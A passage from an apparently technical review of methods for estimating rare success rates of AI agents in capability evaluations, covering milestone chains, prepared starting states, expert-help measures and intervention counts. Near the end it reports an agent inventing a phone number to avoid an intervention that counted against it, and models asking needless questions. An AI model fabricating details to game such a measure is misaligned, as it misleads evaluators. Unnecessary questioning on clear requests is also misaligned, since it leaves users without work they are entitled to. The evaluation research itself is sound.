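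A high estimate also can't be too low by a large factor, because no success rate exceeds 100%. An estimate of 39%, for example, can be at most 2.6 times too low. Only the agent script task had an estimate low enough to be too low by a very large factor, and its measured rate under the lenient rule was about 30 times the estimate. That measured rate comes from three successes in 100 runs (95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%), but even 0.6% is several times the estimate.

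No measured rate was below 1%, so the experiment doesn't test the method on the very rare successes it is meant to estimate. A task with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had a 90% chance of no successes in 100 full runs, which would have left nothing to compare the estimate with.

The experiment also couldn't show how much the agents gained from being told which intermediate results to submit, because the full runs and the stage runs used the same prompt.

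With 10,000 full runs, an evaluator can usually tell whether a milestone estimate of 1 in 1,000 is half the true success rate. The evaluator should see about 10 successes if the estimate is right and about 20 if the true rate is twice as high. Rejecting the estimate after 16 or more successes would wrongly reject a correct estimate about 5% of the time and catch the twofold error 84% of the time.

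Larger errors in an estimate take fewer runs to detect. If the estimate is 1 in 1,000 but the true rate is 1 in 100, 300 full runs give an 80% chance of at least two successes, which would happen less than 4% of the time if the estimate were correct. If the true rate is instead 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a success to reject the estimate at the 5% level.

The long command-line tasks described earlier cost an average of $10.80 per run, so 10,000 runs of one task would cost about $108,000. Short tasks are much cheaper. In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), tasks with 20 subtasks cost between $0.004 and $0.17 per run, depending on the model, so 10,000 runs would cost between $40 and $1,700.

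### Chains that do better than the product

Later studies mostly test a simpler estimate than the one Højmark and colleagues used. These studies measure a fresh agent's success rate on each subtask separately and multiply the rates. This is similar to testing stages from prepared states.

Wan and colleagues built simulated online services in which agents have to repair failed requests, renew expired logins and fetch data. Each task was a single subtask or a chain of up to 20 subtasks that build on each other. They ran 19 models five times on every task and predicted each model's success on a chain from its success rates on the single subtasks in the same simulated world. For chains of two, the predicted and measured success rates were both 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41% and the measured rate was 74%.

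Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons for this gap but don't measure how much each contributes. First, the grading checks only the final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made 14 tool calls, so agents were evidently skipping much of the listed work. Second, a model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest. Testing each subtask with a fresh agent therefore makes the estimate too low, as with the agent that misreads its instructions.

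The average of 74% also leaves out two of the eleven worlds, where no model ever completed a 20-subtask chain. In seven of the other nine, the models completed about 92% of the chains. In the remaining two they completed 18% and 4%, and in almost all the failures the agent brought the simulated service to the correct state but then failed at the final answer. Success depended mostly on whether a world contained one very hard requirement. The product of twenty fairly high subtask success rates is a poor estimate for such a task, and it can be too high for some worlds even though it is too low on average.

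*CodeWalk* (2026) has a similar gap between estimated and measured success rates. It tests whether models can work out how a program's running time grows with its input, using programs of up to ten stages that feed into each other. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 68.8% of one-stage programs and 35.0% of ten-stage ones, while raising 68.8% to the tenth power gives only about 2%. Part of the reason may be that the answer is a single formula for the whole program, which can be right even if the model has misjudged a minor stage.

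Agents can also recover from failed stages. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested seven models on writing code that reconstructs scientific images, and sorted the results by whether the plan and the code modules passed their own checks. Of 57 end-to-end attempts, 17 succeeded, but the plan and the modules had both passed in only 5 of those 17. An evaluator who treated both checks as necessary milestones would have estimated a success rate of 9% instead of the measured 30%. When the plan passed but the modules failed, the agent still succeeded in 8 of 22 cases, because it could use error messages and poor images to work out what to fix.

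### Chains that do worse than the product

In other studies, the product of the separate success rates is higher than the measured success rate on the whole task. *R-Horizon* (2025) linked maths problems so that a number in each later problem depends on the previous answer, and had models solve the whole chain in one response. A chain counted as solved only if every answer was right. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) did the same with pairs of grade-school problems, and the cheaper models in particular scored below the product of their accuracies on the two separate problems.

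The table shows some of the results. For the maths problems and the programs, the prediction is the average accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain, which approximates the product. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Study and model | Length of chain | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 19 models | 20 | 41% | 74% |
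| *CodeWalk*, Kimi K3 | 10 | 1% | 39% |
| *CodeWalk*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 2% | 35% |
| *CodeWalk*, Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 29% | 4% |
| *R-Horizon*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 5 | 72% | 69% |
| *R-Horizon*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 5 | 67% | 29% |
| *R-Horizon*, DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 5 | 51% | 25% |
| *R-Horizon*, R1-Qwen-7B, easier problems | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Much of this shortfall seems to come from limits that models never reach on a single problem. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, ran out of its budget on almost every failed program with two or more stages, although the same budget was enough for one stage. In the maths chains, models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and each model's errors clustered at a particular response length, around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for R1-Qwen-7B. An evaluator who gives an agent a fresh budget at every stage will miss these failures.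 Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting each stage with the number of messages left from the one before.

In the maths chains, models got the last answer right far more often than they got all the answers right, so grading only the last answer would give a much higher success rate, as the lenient rule did in the 2024 experiment. The gap should be impossible if each problem needs the previous answer. A likely explanation is that the models had seen some of the problems in training.

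Errors in an agent's own earlier work can also cause failures that testing each stage separately doesn't reveal. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 manage an investment portfolio in nine stages, starting from a client's list of limits on what the portfolio could hold. All 33 portfolios met the client's limits when every stage received correct inputs, but none of 33 did when each stage worked from the agent's own earlier outputs. In the first stage, the agent wrote the limits in a form that a later program couldn't read, so the program dropped some of them without warning. The compliance stage then checked the portfolio against the same faulty list and approved it. The experiment covered only one model and one client.

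*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 milestones from the histories of seven software projects. Agents that started each milestone from a correct version of the code scored over 80%, while those that built on their own earlier code scored at most 38%. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 93% to 21%. The agents could still add new features late in a project, but they kept breaking old ones, and these failures accumulated. The scores include partial credit, so they don't give a success rate for a whole project.

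### When the product should work

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax in five steps, offers a general explanation for why the product of the step success rates can be too low or too high an estimate of overall accuracy. It is too low when the agents' mistakes cluster on the same hard cases, and too high when the mistakes spread over different cases or arise as one step hands its results to the next. A fixed correction factor won't work, because the direction of the error varies between tasks and even between models on the same task.

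The product should be accurate when the steps are nearly independent and the test conditions match the real ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, created such conditions for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A new model call handled each move and saw only what it needed for that move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of the others. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

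1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a per-step success rate of p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues measured the per-step success rate on a random sample of steps, and the full run then finished without an error. The sampled steps were tested under the same conditions as the full run, because there is one correct position before each move and the model has no other history to remember. One successful run only excludes full-run success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level, so it isn't a precise check of the predicted rate.

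The puzzle also has a known number of steps, unlike most agent tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The number of steps in an agent's runs therefore partly reflects its mistakes.

### A test that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares a milestone estimate with a measured success rate near 1 in 1,000. Researchers could do this with harmless tasks and a cheap model that rarely completes them:

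1. They choose the milestones and measure each stage, both from prepared states and from resampled starts.
2. Before any full run, they publish the estimate and its upper bound.
3. They run thousands of full attempts, without telling the agent about the milestones, and grade only the outcome.
4. They check which successful runs passed every milestone in order.

The last step separates two sources of error. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 1,000, but 40 of 10,000 full runs succeed, 20 of them by the listed route. Other routes account for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of two must come from the stage measurements, for example because the agent started from worse positions than it reaches in successful runs.

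Researchers learn little about other tasks from testing one, because the errors vary so much between tasks. With the same 10,000 runs, they could instead make 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks with estimates near 1 in 1,000. If the estimates are right, they should again see about 10 successes in total. If 5 of the tasks have a true rate of 10%, they should see about 60, with about 50 of them on those 5 tasks. Such underestimates matter most for safety, because they make a fairly capable agent look harmless.

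Evaluators could use fewer resources by publishing milestone estimates for an agent that always fails, then seeing which tasks stronger, later agents complete first. The closest existing record is from AISI's simulated company networks, which later models took over after earlier ones failed. Such results can show whether the estimates rank tasks in the right order and whether successful runs pass the milestones that the evaluator thought were necessary. They can't confirm the success rate estimated for the earlier agent, because a later agent has different success rates at every stage.

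## Starting an agent from a state it did not reach itself

To apply the chain rule, an evaluator needs each stage's success rate among runs that have passed the earlier stages. Those runs arrive in many different states. A state includes the files on the machine, the programs running, the conversation so far and any plan the agent has formed. Write D(x) for the share of arriving runs that are in state x, and s(x) for the chance of passing the next stage from x. The chain rule calls for the average over all states

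Σ D(x) × s(x)

A golden start replaces this average with the success rate from a single state that a human expert built. Resampled starts come from D, so they give the right rate on average. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that golden solutions could make an agent look better or worse than it was.

### Tidy starting points

Suppose an agent that passes a stage leaves a clean state 20% of the time and a messy one, perhaps with a wrong setting it hasn't noticed, 80% of the time. It passes the next stage 50% of the time from a clean state and 5% of the time from a messy one, so its true pass rate for that stage is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. An evaluator who starts every run from a clean golden state will measure about 50%. More runs reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

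A five-stage task has four such joins, which together inflate the estimate about 160-fold. If the agent also passes the first stage half the time, its true end-to-end success rate is about 1 in 5,200, but the estimate is 1 in 32.

This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to leave a mess after every stage, whatever state it started from. In software projects the mess builds up. Deng and colleagues found that agents scored far better on correct human-written code than on their own code, and that the gap widened as a project went on. Inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's errors in later milestones.

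A stricter milestone reduces the problem. If the evaluator in the example counts a stage as passed only when it leaves a clean state, each join contributes 20% × 50% = 10% instead of the true 14%. This estimate is too low because it leaves out runs that recover from a mess. After four joins it is about a quarter of the true rate, while the looser milestone gave an estimate 160 times the true rate.

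Recognising a clean state is the hard part. A milestone in Deng and colleagues' benchmark has, on average, about 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,200 tests of old behaviour. An evaluator of a dangerous task is unlikely to have anything comparable.

### One fact that decides several stages

A fresh start also discards any advantage the run already had, which can make the estimate too low, as with the agent that misreads its instructions. Suppose both stages of a task depend only on whether the agent thinks of one fact, such as the unusual setting in the wallet program, and it does so in a fraction r of its runs. The true success rate is r, but multiplying the two stages' success rates measured from fresh starts gives r².

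Milder differences between runs also bias the estimate. Let a and b be one run's chances of passing two stages. The true rate is the average of a × b over all runs, whereas fresh starts give the average of a times the average of b. The true rate exceeds this estimate by the covariance of a and b, which is positive when the same runs tend to do well at both stages. If half of an agent's runs have a 30% chance at every stage and the other half have a 10% chance, fresh starts give 4% for two stages, but the true rate is 5%. Over ten stages, the true rate is about 29 times the estimate.

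A golden start causes this error when the expert's saved work happens to leave out the unusual setting. If the expert's configuration file shows the setting, the agent passes the second stage every time, and the product r × 100% is correct. If the expert left no trace of it, the product is r², which is too low.

Notes in a prepared state can reveal even more. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% with a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules. An evaluator who adds a summary of "work so far" to a golden state may be doing the hardest part of the task for the agent.

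### Seven starting points and one success

Both kinds of start seemed to give wrong estimates on the agent script task from the 2024 experiment, in which the agent modifies a small program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first stage, and all seven solutions looked poor. Resampled starts from those runs gave a milestone estimate of 0.1%. When Højmark and colleagues reran the second stage from a golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate under the strict rule was 1%. By these figures, the agent passed the second stage more than half the time from the golden solution, but only about 1% of the time from its own work.

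The researchers blamed the low estimate on the poor first-stage solutions, but this agent usually produces poor solutions, so starting from them is correct in principle. The problem was using only seven of them. Suppose the agent can always finish from one in seven of its passing solutions and never from the others, which would give the measured 1% overall. Then in (6/7)⁷, or 34%, of tests, none of the seven starting points would be a good one, and every second-stage run would fail.

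The published upper bound of 0.3% doesn't account for this, because it treats the 100 second-stage runs as independent. The uniform-prior method gives about 0.3% when none of those runs succeed, and one success would have raised the bound to about 0.5%.

The measured 1% is uncertain too, since it comes from a single success in 100 runs. Its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both estimates. A true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about 10% of the time, and a true rate of 4.3% would produce one or none about 7% of the time. The choice of start can therefore change an estimate roughly 40-fold, but these runs can't establish which estimate was closer to the truth.

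### Compounding errors in imitation learning

A similar problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the program only on states the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that once trained, the program meets states determined by its own actions. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes.

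Suppose a task has H steps and the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each state on the expert's path. The chance that its first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The expected number of mistakes per run is then about εH²/2, compared with εH if a mistake did not affect later steps. With ε = 1% and H = 20, that is about 2 mistakes instead of 0.2.

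*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as εH² or H, whichever is smaller. It also proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during training.

Evaluating from golden starts measures something like ε, the error rate on the expert's path. This would be enough if only flawless runs counted, because a run without mistakes never leaves the path, so the success rate would be exactly (1 − ε)ᴴ. The estimate is misleading when a run can leave the path and still pass the milestone, because the run then begins the next stage from a state that nobody tested.

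The best-known remedy in imitation learning is to collect examples from the states that the learner itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed doing this with a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the examples so far. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces the H² in the bound with μH, where μ reflects how much a single mistake worsens the outcome when the expert takes over afterwards. Resampled starts apply the same idea to testing, by starting the agent from states that it reaches itself.

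The theory also suggests that golden starts do little harm when an agent can easily repair its mistakes. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) explains that a learner can't recover from a mistake if it doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions. A language model agent can often learn this by running its code and reading the error messages. The worst case is therefore probably rarer for such agents than for a program trained by behavioural cloning, at least on tasks with quick feedback.

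### Agents that take over unfinished work

In 2026, several groups tested agents that continue a task another agent started, mostly to save money by switching between cheap and expensive models. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran two pairs of models on 500 real software problems. They switched models at seven points, none later than the starting model's median run length. The second model received the edited files, either alone or with the full history of the first model's run. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the switch points.

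| Model that finishes | Model that starts | Finishing model alone, from scratch | Takes over files only | Takes over files and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% |

A golden start resembles the last two rows, where a weaker agent takes over from a stronger one. With files and history, Haiku gained 11 points and Luna 17. Some of this gain came from part of the work already being done, so it doesn't measure the effect of a tidy state alone. A stronger model taking over from a weaker one also started with part of the work done, but it solved fewer problems than it did from scratch. It lost 4 to 7 points when given only the weaker model's files. When given the history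 as well, Opus lost 10 points and Sol 16.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, replayed a model's recorded actions to restore its workspace at a chosen point, then had another model continue. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, success depended more on which model did the first three quarters of a run than on which model finished it. Kimi K3 solved 73% of tasks alone. When it took over from the smaller Qwen3.8-27B three quarters of the way through, it solved 50% with Qwen's history in a log file and 37% with the history directly in its conversation. Qwen solved 76% when it took over from Kimi at the same point.

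Prepared states can also contain the insight that a crux step requires. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.6 Sol was fitting peaks in a spectrum and worked out partway through that the horizontal axis needed converting. When Qwen took over before this discovery, it failed because it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates, but it succeeded when it took over afterwards.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, come closest to an evaluator's situation, because some of their agents took over from the same model. They interrupted runs by Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points across 75 coding tasks and had a fresh copy of Qwen continue from the same files. It solved 46% with the files alone and 53% with a full record of the earlier run. It also took a median of 99 logged actions and results without the record, compared with 41 with it.

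These solve rates include 61 points at which the files already contained a correct solution. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing was broken, the three models KC and Budathoki tested as successors solved 14% to 24% from the files alone, and 24% to 28% with whichever form of record or notes worked best for each. An evaluator who saves an agent's files but not its conversation can therefore underestimate the success rate, even from a state the agent reached itself. The underestimate is likely to be larger under a tight step limit, because the agent uses steps to work out what has already happened.

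### Choosing the starting points

Resampled starts avoid most of these problems if the evaluator saves the whole state, including the conversation, and has enough different starting points. In the agent script example, the chance of having no good starting point is 34% with seven successful first-stage runs but only about 1% with thirty. The evaluator should also run the next stage several times from each start and compare the results. If some starts nearly always lead to success and others never do, the error bars should be based on the number of starts, not the number of runs.

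When no run passes a stage, the evaluator has nothing to resample, and several golden states are better than one, particularly if different experts build them and some contain ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example, runs started from these states would have success rates between 5% and 50%, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how often the agent would reach each state.

For a safety claim, the evaluator can use the highest rate, because an average is never above its maximum. This works only if the agent wouldn't do better from a state it reached itself. KC and Budathoki's results show that an agent can benefit from its own history. A state that reveals every fact the agent needs is the safest choice for an upper bound, but it can make the bound very loose.

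Another option is to replay the expert's actions on a fresh machine and have the agent write its own notes on them before continuing. Replaying restores the same files only if each command gives the same result every time, which rules out many tasks that use live websites. There is little evidence that notes in the agent's own words help. Ganz and colleagues compared summaries written by the model that started the work with summaries written by the model taking over. Solve rates differed by at most about 3 percentage points, and neither kind was consistently better.

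What the writer of the notes can see seems to matter more. Liu compared one agent that played eight times and kept its whole history to a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed on a note of up to 300 characters. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history, depending on the model. Passing on the complete record instead of a note removed the loss. In the worlds where the loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of it when their writers could read the full record of earlier attempts. Building each summary on the previous one caused most of the loss, so an evaluator who needs short notes at several stages should write each one from the full record.

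An evaluator can check golden starts at any stage the agent sometimes reaches unaided. In the wallet task, the agent downloads the software in half its runs, so the evaluator can measure the success rate of the wallet stage from the states those runs reached and from the golden state. If the golden rate is three times the other, the evaluator has reason to suspect that golden rates for later stages are also too high, although the size of the error may differ.

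## Measuring expert help in bits and in rates

A prepared state lets an evaluator test a later stage, but it doesn't help if the agent fails that stage from every starting point. For such stages, Phuong and colleagues fall back on expert best-of-N, which converts a human expert's help into a success rate.

### Where the charge in bits comes from

At each step of a run, the agent proposes a list of actions, with the most likely first, and the expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 actions per step when they tested the method. The evaluator removes duplicates from the list and, if the expert picks action number i, counts log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6, the third as 3.6 and the sixteenth as 8.1.

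The formula comes from information theory. Suppose the expert sends a message that names the chosen action, and action i comes up with probability pᵢ. The most efficient code uses short messages for likely actions and long ones for unlikely actions, with about −log₂ pᵢ bits for action i. Phuong and colleagues assumed that pᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)). This equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum and the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities also fall fairly slowly as i grows. The sixteenth action has a probability of 1 in 272, compared with 1 in 65,536 under the simpler assumption pᵢ = 1/2ⁱ.

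To get a success rate, the evaluator adds up the bits for the whole run and calculates

p ≈ 2^(−bits)

which is the same as multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert takes the first, third, first and second actions while steering an agent through the wallet task, the charge is 8.2 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288. This is the chance that somebody who picked from each list at random, with the assumed probabilities, would make the same four choices as the expert. Whether it is also the agent's chance of success depends on whether the assumed probabilities describe the agent, and nobody measures that.

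### One bit for every easy step

Even a perfect agent is assigned at least 1 bit of help per step, because choosing the first action on the list counts as 1 bit. Eight trivial steps therefore give an estimate of 1/256, or about 0.4%. This is the published estimate for "double then double", the eight-stage task from the milestone experiment, which the agent solved in 96% of its unaided runs. An agent that used all 30 messages allowed in these tests and always proposed a good action first would get an estimate of about 1 in a billion.

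Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can fix this. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, adds a bit but hardly changes the success rate, so the easy task eventually needs as many bits as a hard one. For example, eight trivial steps need 8 bits, about the same as a single difficult step at which the expert has to go down to the sixteenth action. A function from bits to success rates would have to give both tasks the same rate.

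Højmark and colleagues expect that assuming different probabilities could reduce the problem but not remove it. If the first action had a probability of 99%, a trivial step would take only 0.01 bits. But all later actions would then share the remaining 1%, so the second would take at least 6.6 bits. An agent whose first action is wrong half the time, which is a mild weakness, would need at least that many bits in half of its steps.

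### The correct weight for a step

Expert best-of-N resembles importance sampling, and a simple case shows the correct weight. Suppose a fraction r of the agent's possible actions at some step make progress. An expert who picks at random among the good actions makes each one 1/r times as likely as it would be without help, so the correct weight is r.

The next table compares r with the average weight that best-of-N would assign if the list were unlimited and in random order.

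| Share of actions that make progress (r) | Average best-of-N weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

The weights are nearly right for hard steps but much too low for easy ones. A long task usually has many easy steps, and their errors multiply. With ten steps at r = 90%, the agent would succeed in 35% of runs, but the average estimate would be about 1 in 2,100.

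Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, because a success rate of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. This pushes the estimate up. For a step with r = 1% and a list of 16 actions, the list contains no good action in 85% of runs, and those runs fail. In the other 15% the average weight is about 6%, six times the true rate. An evaluator could avoid this by averaging the probabilities instead of the bits and counting each failed run as zero.

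Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. If 15 of the agent's 16 proposals are the same wrong action and the other is a good one, the good action becomes second on a list of two and gets a weight of 1/6 instead of about 1/16.

The estimate also depends on the expert. Suppose two experts watch the same agent, and at each of five steps one accepts the first action while the other rejects two and accepts the third. The second expert's estimate would be 6⁵, or about 7,800, times lower. Experts do disagree on a related question. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement various work tasks need. Their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews to limit the spread of the ratings. Rating human involvement is different from picking an action, however, and Højmark and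 colleagues did not measure how much their own experts differed.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, 2024), posted online two months before the paper, proposed an alternative called the Expert Completion Ratio, which estimates r directly. At each step the evaluator samples ten actions and keeps any duplicates. The expert counts how many of the ten make progress, then picks the best one for the agent to carry out. If 7, 10 and 4 of the ten actions make progress at three successive steps, the estimate is about 0.7 × 1 × 0.4, or 28%. A run that the expert can't steer to the goal counts as 0%.

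The calculation also makes a small correction for sample size, using the same Bayesian method as the milestone bounds but a much weaker prior. With the milestone method's uniform prior, ten good actions out of ten would give a rate of 11/12 for the step, and eight such steps would give only 50%. The new method instead adds 1/50 of a success and 1/50 of a failure to each step's counts. Eight perfect steps then give 98.4%, the published estimate for "double then double".

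The table shows both methods on the ten tasks from the milestone experiment, ordered by the agent's measured success rate. That rate comes from 100 unaided runs under the lenient rule, which counts only the final answer. Each expert estimate is an average over three runs.

| Task | Measured rate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | below 0.05% | 8% |
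| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 65% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 70% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98% |

Best-of-N estimates were too low on every task, by a factor of about 4 for the agent script task and about 200 for the scavenger hunt. They also ranked the tasks incorrectly. The agent script task, by far the hardest, got a higher estimate than three tasks that the agents solved in 79% to 96% of runs.

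The Expert Completion Ratio did much better, averaging 41% over the ten tasks, compared with a measured average of 58% and a best-of-N average of 3%. But it was too low on eight of the ten tasks, by a factor of almost four on freon volume. On the other nine tasks, it was within 12 points of the rate under the strict rule, which also requires every intermediate answer in order. The expert may have recognised progress more easily when the agent followed the expected route.

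The method makes two weak assumptions, which bias the estimate in opposite directions. One is that an action the expert rejects can never lead to success. Suppose an agent makes a useless move 30% of the time at each of ten steps but always notices and corrects it. The agent will nearly always succeed if it has enough messages left, but the method will estimate its success rate at 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This error is likely to grow as agents get better at correcting their mistakes.

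The other assumption is that all actions that make progress lead to equally good states. The expert always picks the best action, so the run continues from better states than the agent would usually reach. Suppose half of the agent's actions make progress. As in the earlier example, 20% of these lead to a clean state, with a 50% chance of passing the next step, and the rest lead to a messy state, with a 5% chance. About 65% of lists of ten actions include one that leads to a clean state, and the expert then picks it. The average estimate is about 18%, while the true rate is 7%.

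The method also works poorly for a single very hard step. If only 1% of the agent's actions get past it, all ten sampled actions fail in 90% of runs, so three runs would give an estimate of zero about three times out of four. Otherwise, the step's average over the three runs would be at least 3%, because one good action out of ten counts as 10% for that run. The method can produce small nonzero estimates only when the difficulty is spread over many steps, as in a task with ten steps at 30% each, where the success rate is about 6 in a million.

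None of the ten tasks had such a low success rate, and Højmark's post warns against using any method except full runs for critical decisions. The later paper doesn't include the Expert Completion Ratio and instead recommends adapting rare-event simulation. Both expert methods also take a lot of work. An expert may have to consider 480 actions in a single run, with 16 actions at each of up to 30 steps.

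### Counting interventions

When evaluators let people help an agent, most record something simpler, such as how many times a person stepped in. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software, uses two arrangements. In one, an expert watches the agent and takes over when it makes a serious error. In the other, the agent can ask the expert to perform a particular action. The number of interventions depends on the expert's patience in the first arrangement and, in the second, on the agent's ability to notice that it is stuck.

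In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with five interventions. Four resulted from Apple's rules or a crash in the software around the model, and only one from the agent's own failure to find login details it already had. This is good evidence that the agent was close to completing the task alone. Reporting only the total would have made it look much less capable, so the researchers recommend recording when, why and how people step in. They also acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call.

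The same experiment showed that an agent can lower its count by making things up. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and when Apple's form asked for a phone number, it invented one instead of asking. By contrast, models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked unnecessary questions on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests. An agent's count may therefore be high because it is overcautious or low because it makes things up.

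A count of zero interventions doesn't imply success either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Poor judgement caused the failures and nobody stepped in to correct it, so an intervention count has to be reported with a measure of whether the agent reached the goal.

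Counts can still show a trend when the users and the product stay roughly the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that average interventions per session among company staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest coding tasks doubled. But across all users, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns and new users in about 5%, because new users approved each action beforehand. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

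### Expert minutes and the human share of the work

Time is a finer measure of expert help than the number of interventions, since one intervention can take five seconds or an hour. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) measured the time experts spent helping an agent that played Minecraft and asked a human for help after repeated failures. Ten experienced players each helped with all 15 tasks. In one version the expert read the agent's raw log, and in the other a trained language model asked the expert questions and wrote the new plan.

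| Tasks and form of help | Success without help | Success with help | Expert time per task | Expert share of run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, with questions | 64% | 96% | 33 seconds | 7.5% |
| Hard, with questions | 10% | 82% | 79 seconds | 6.3% |
| Hard, with raw log | 10% | 68% | 310 seconds | 20.5% |

The expert's share of the run time was slightly lower on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, even though the agent's unaided success rate was much lower on the hard tasks. Hard tasks take longer, so the same amount of help is a smaller share. Expert time also depended heavily on how the agent presented its problem, since reading logs took about four times as long as answering questions. When the agent asked for help with a stone pickaxe after three failures in a row instead of one, the expert's share fell from nearly 30% to 10%.

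The share of steps or decisions that a human handles has the same weakness. In the espionage campaign described earlier, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. For the same human share, the AI's chance of succeeding without those decisions could vary widely. If there were five and it would have made each one correctly 90% of the time, its chance of getting them all right would be 59%. If it would have made each one correctly 10% of the time, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

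The result also depends on which decisions the evaluator counts and who is helping. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 coding sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to about twelve, so the same agent seems more autonomous when an expert directs it.

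An evaluator who wants a success rate from any of these records has to measure what the agent would have done without the help. One way is to save the agent's full state just before each intervention and start, say, 20 unaided runs from there. If all 20 fail to get past the obstacle, the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate from that state is 14%. The evaluator can then treat each intervention as a milestone, with the same assumptions about starting states and other routes.

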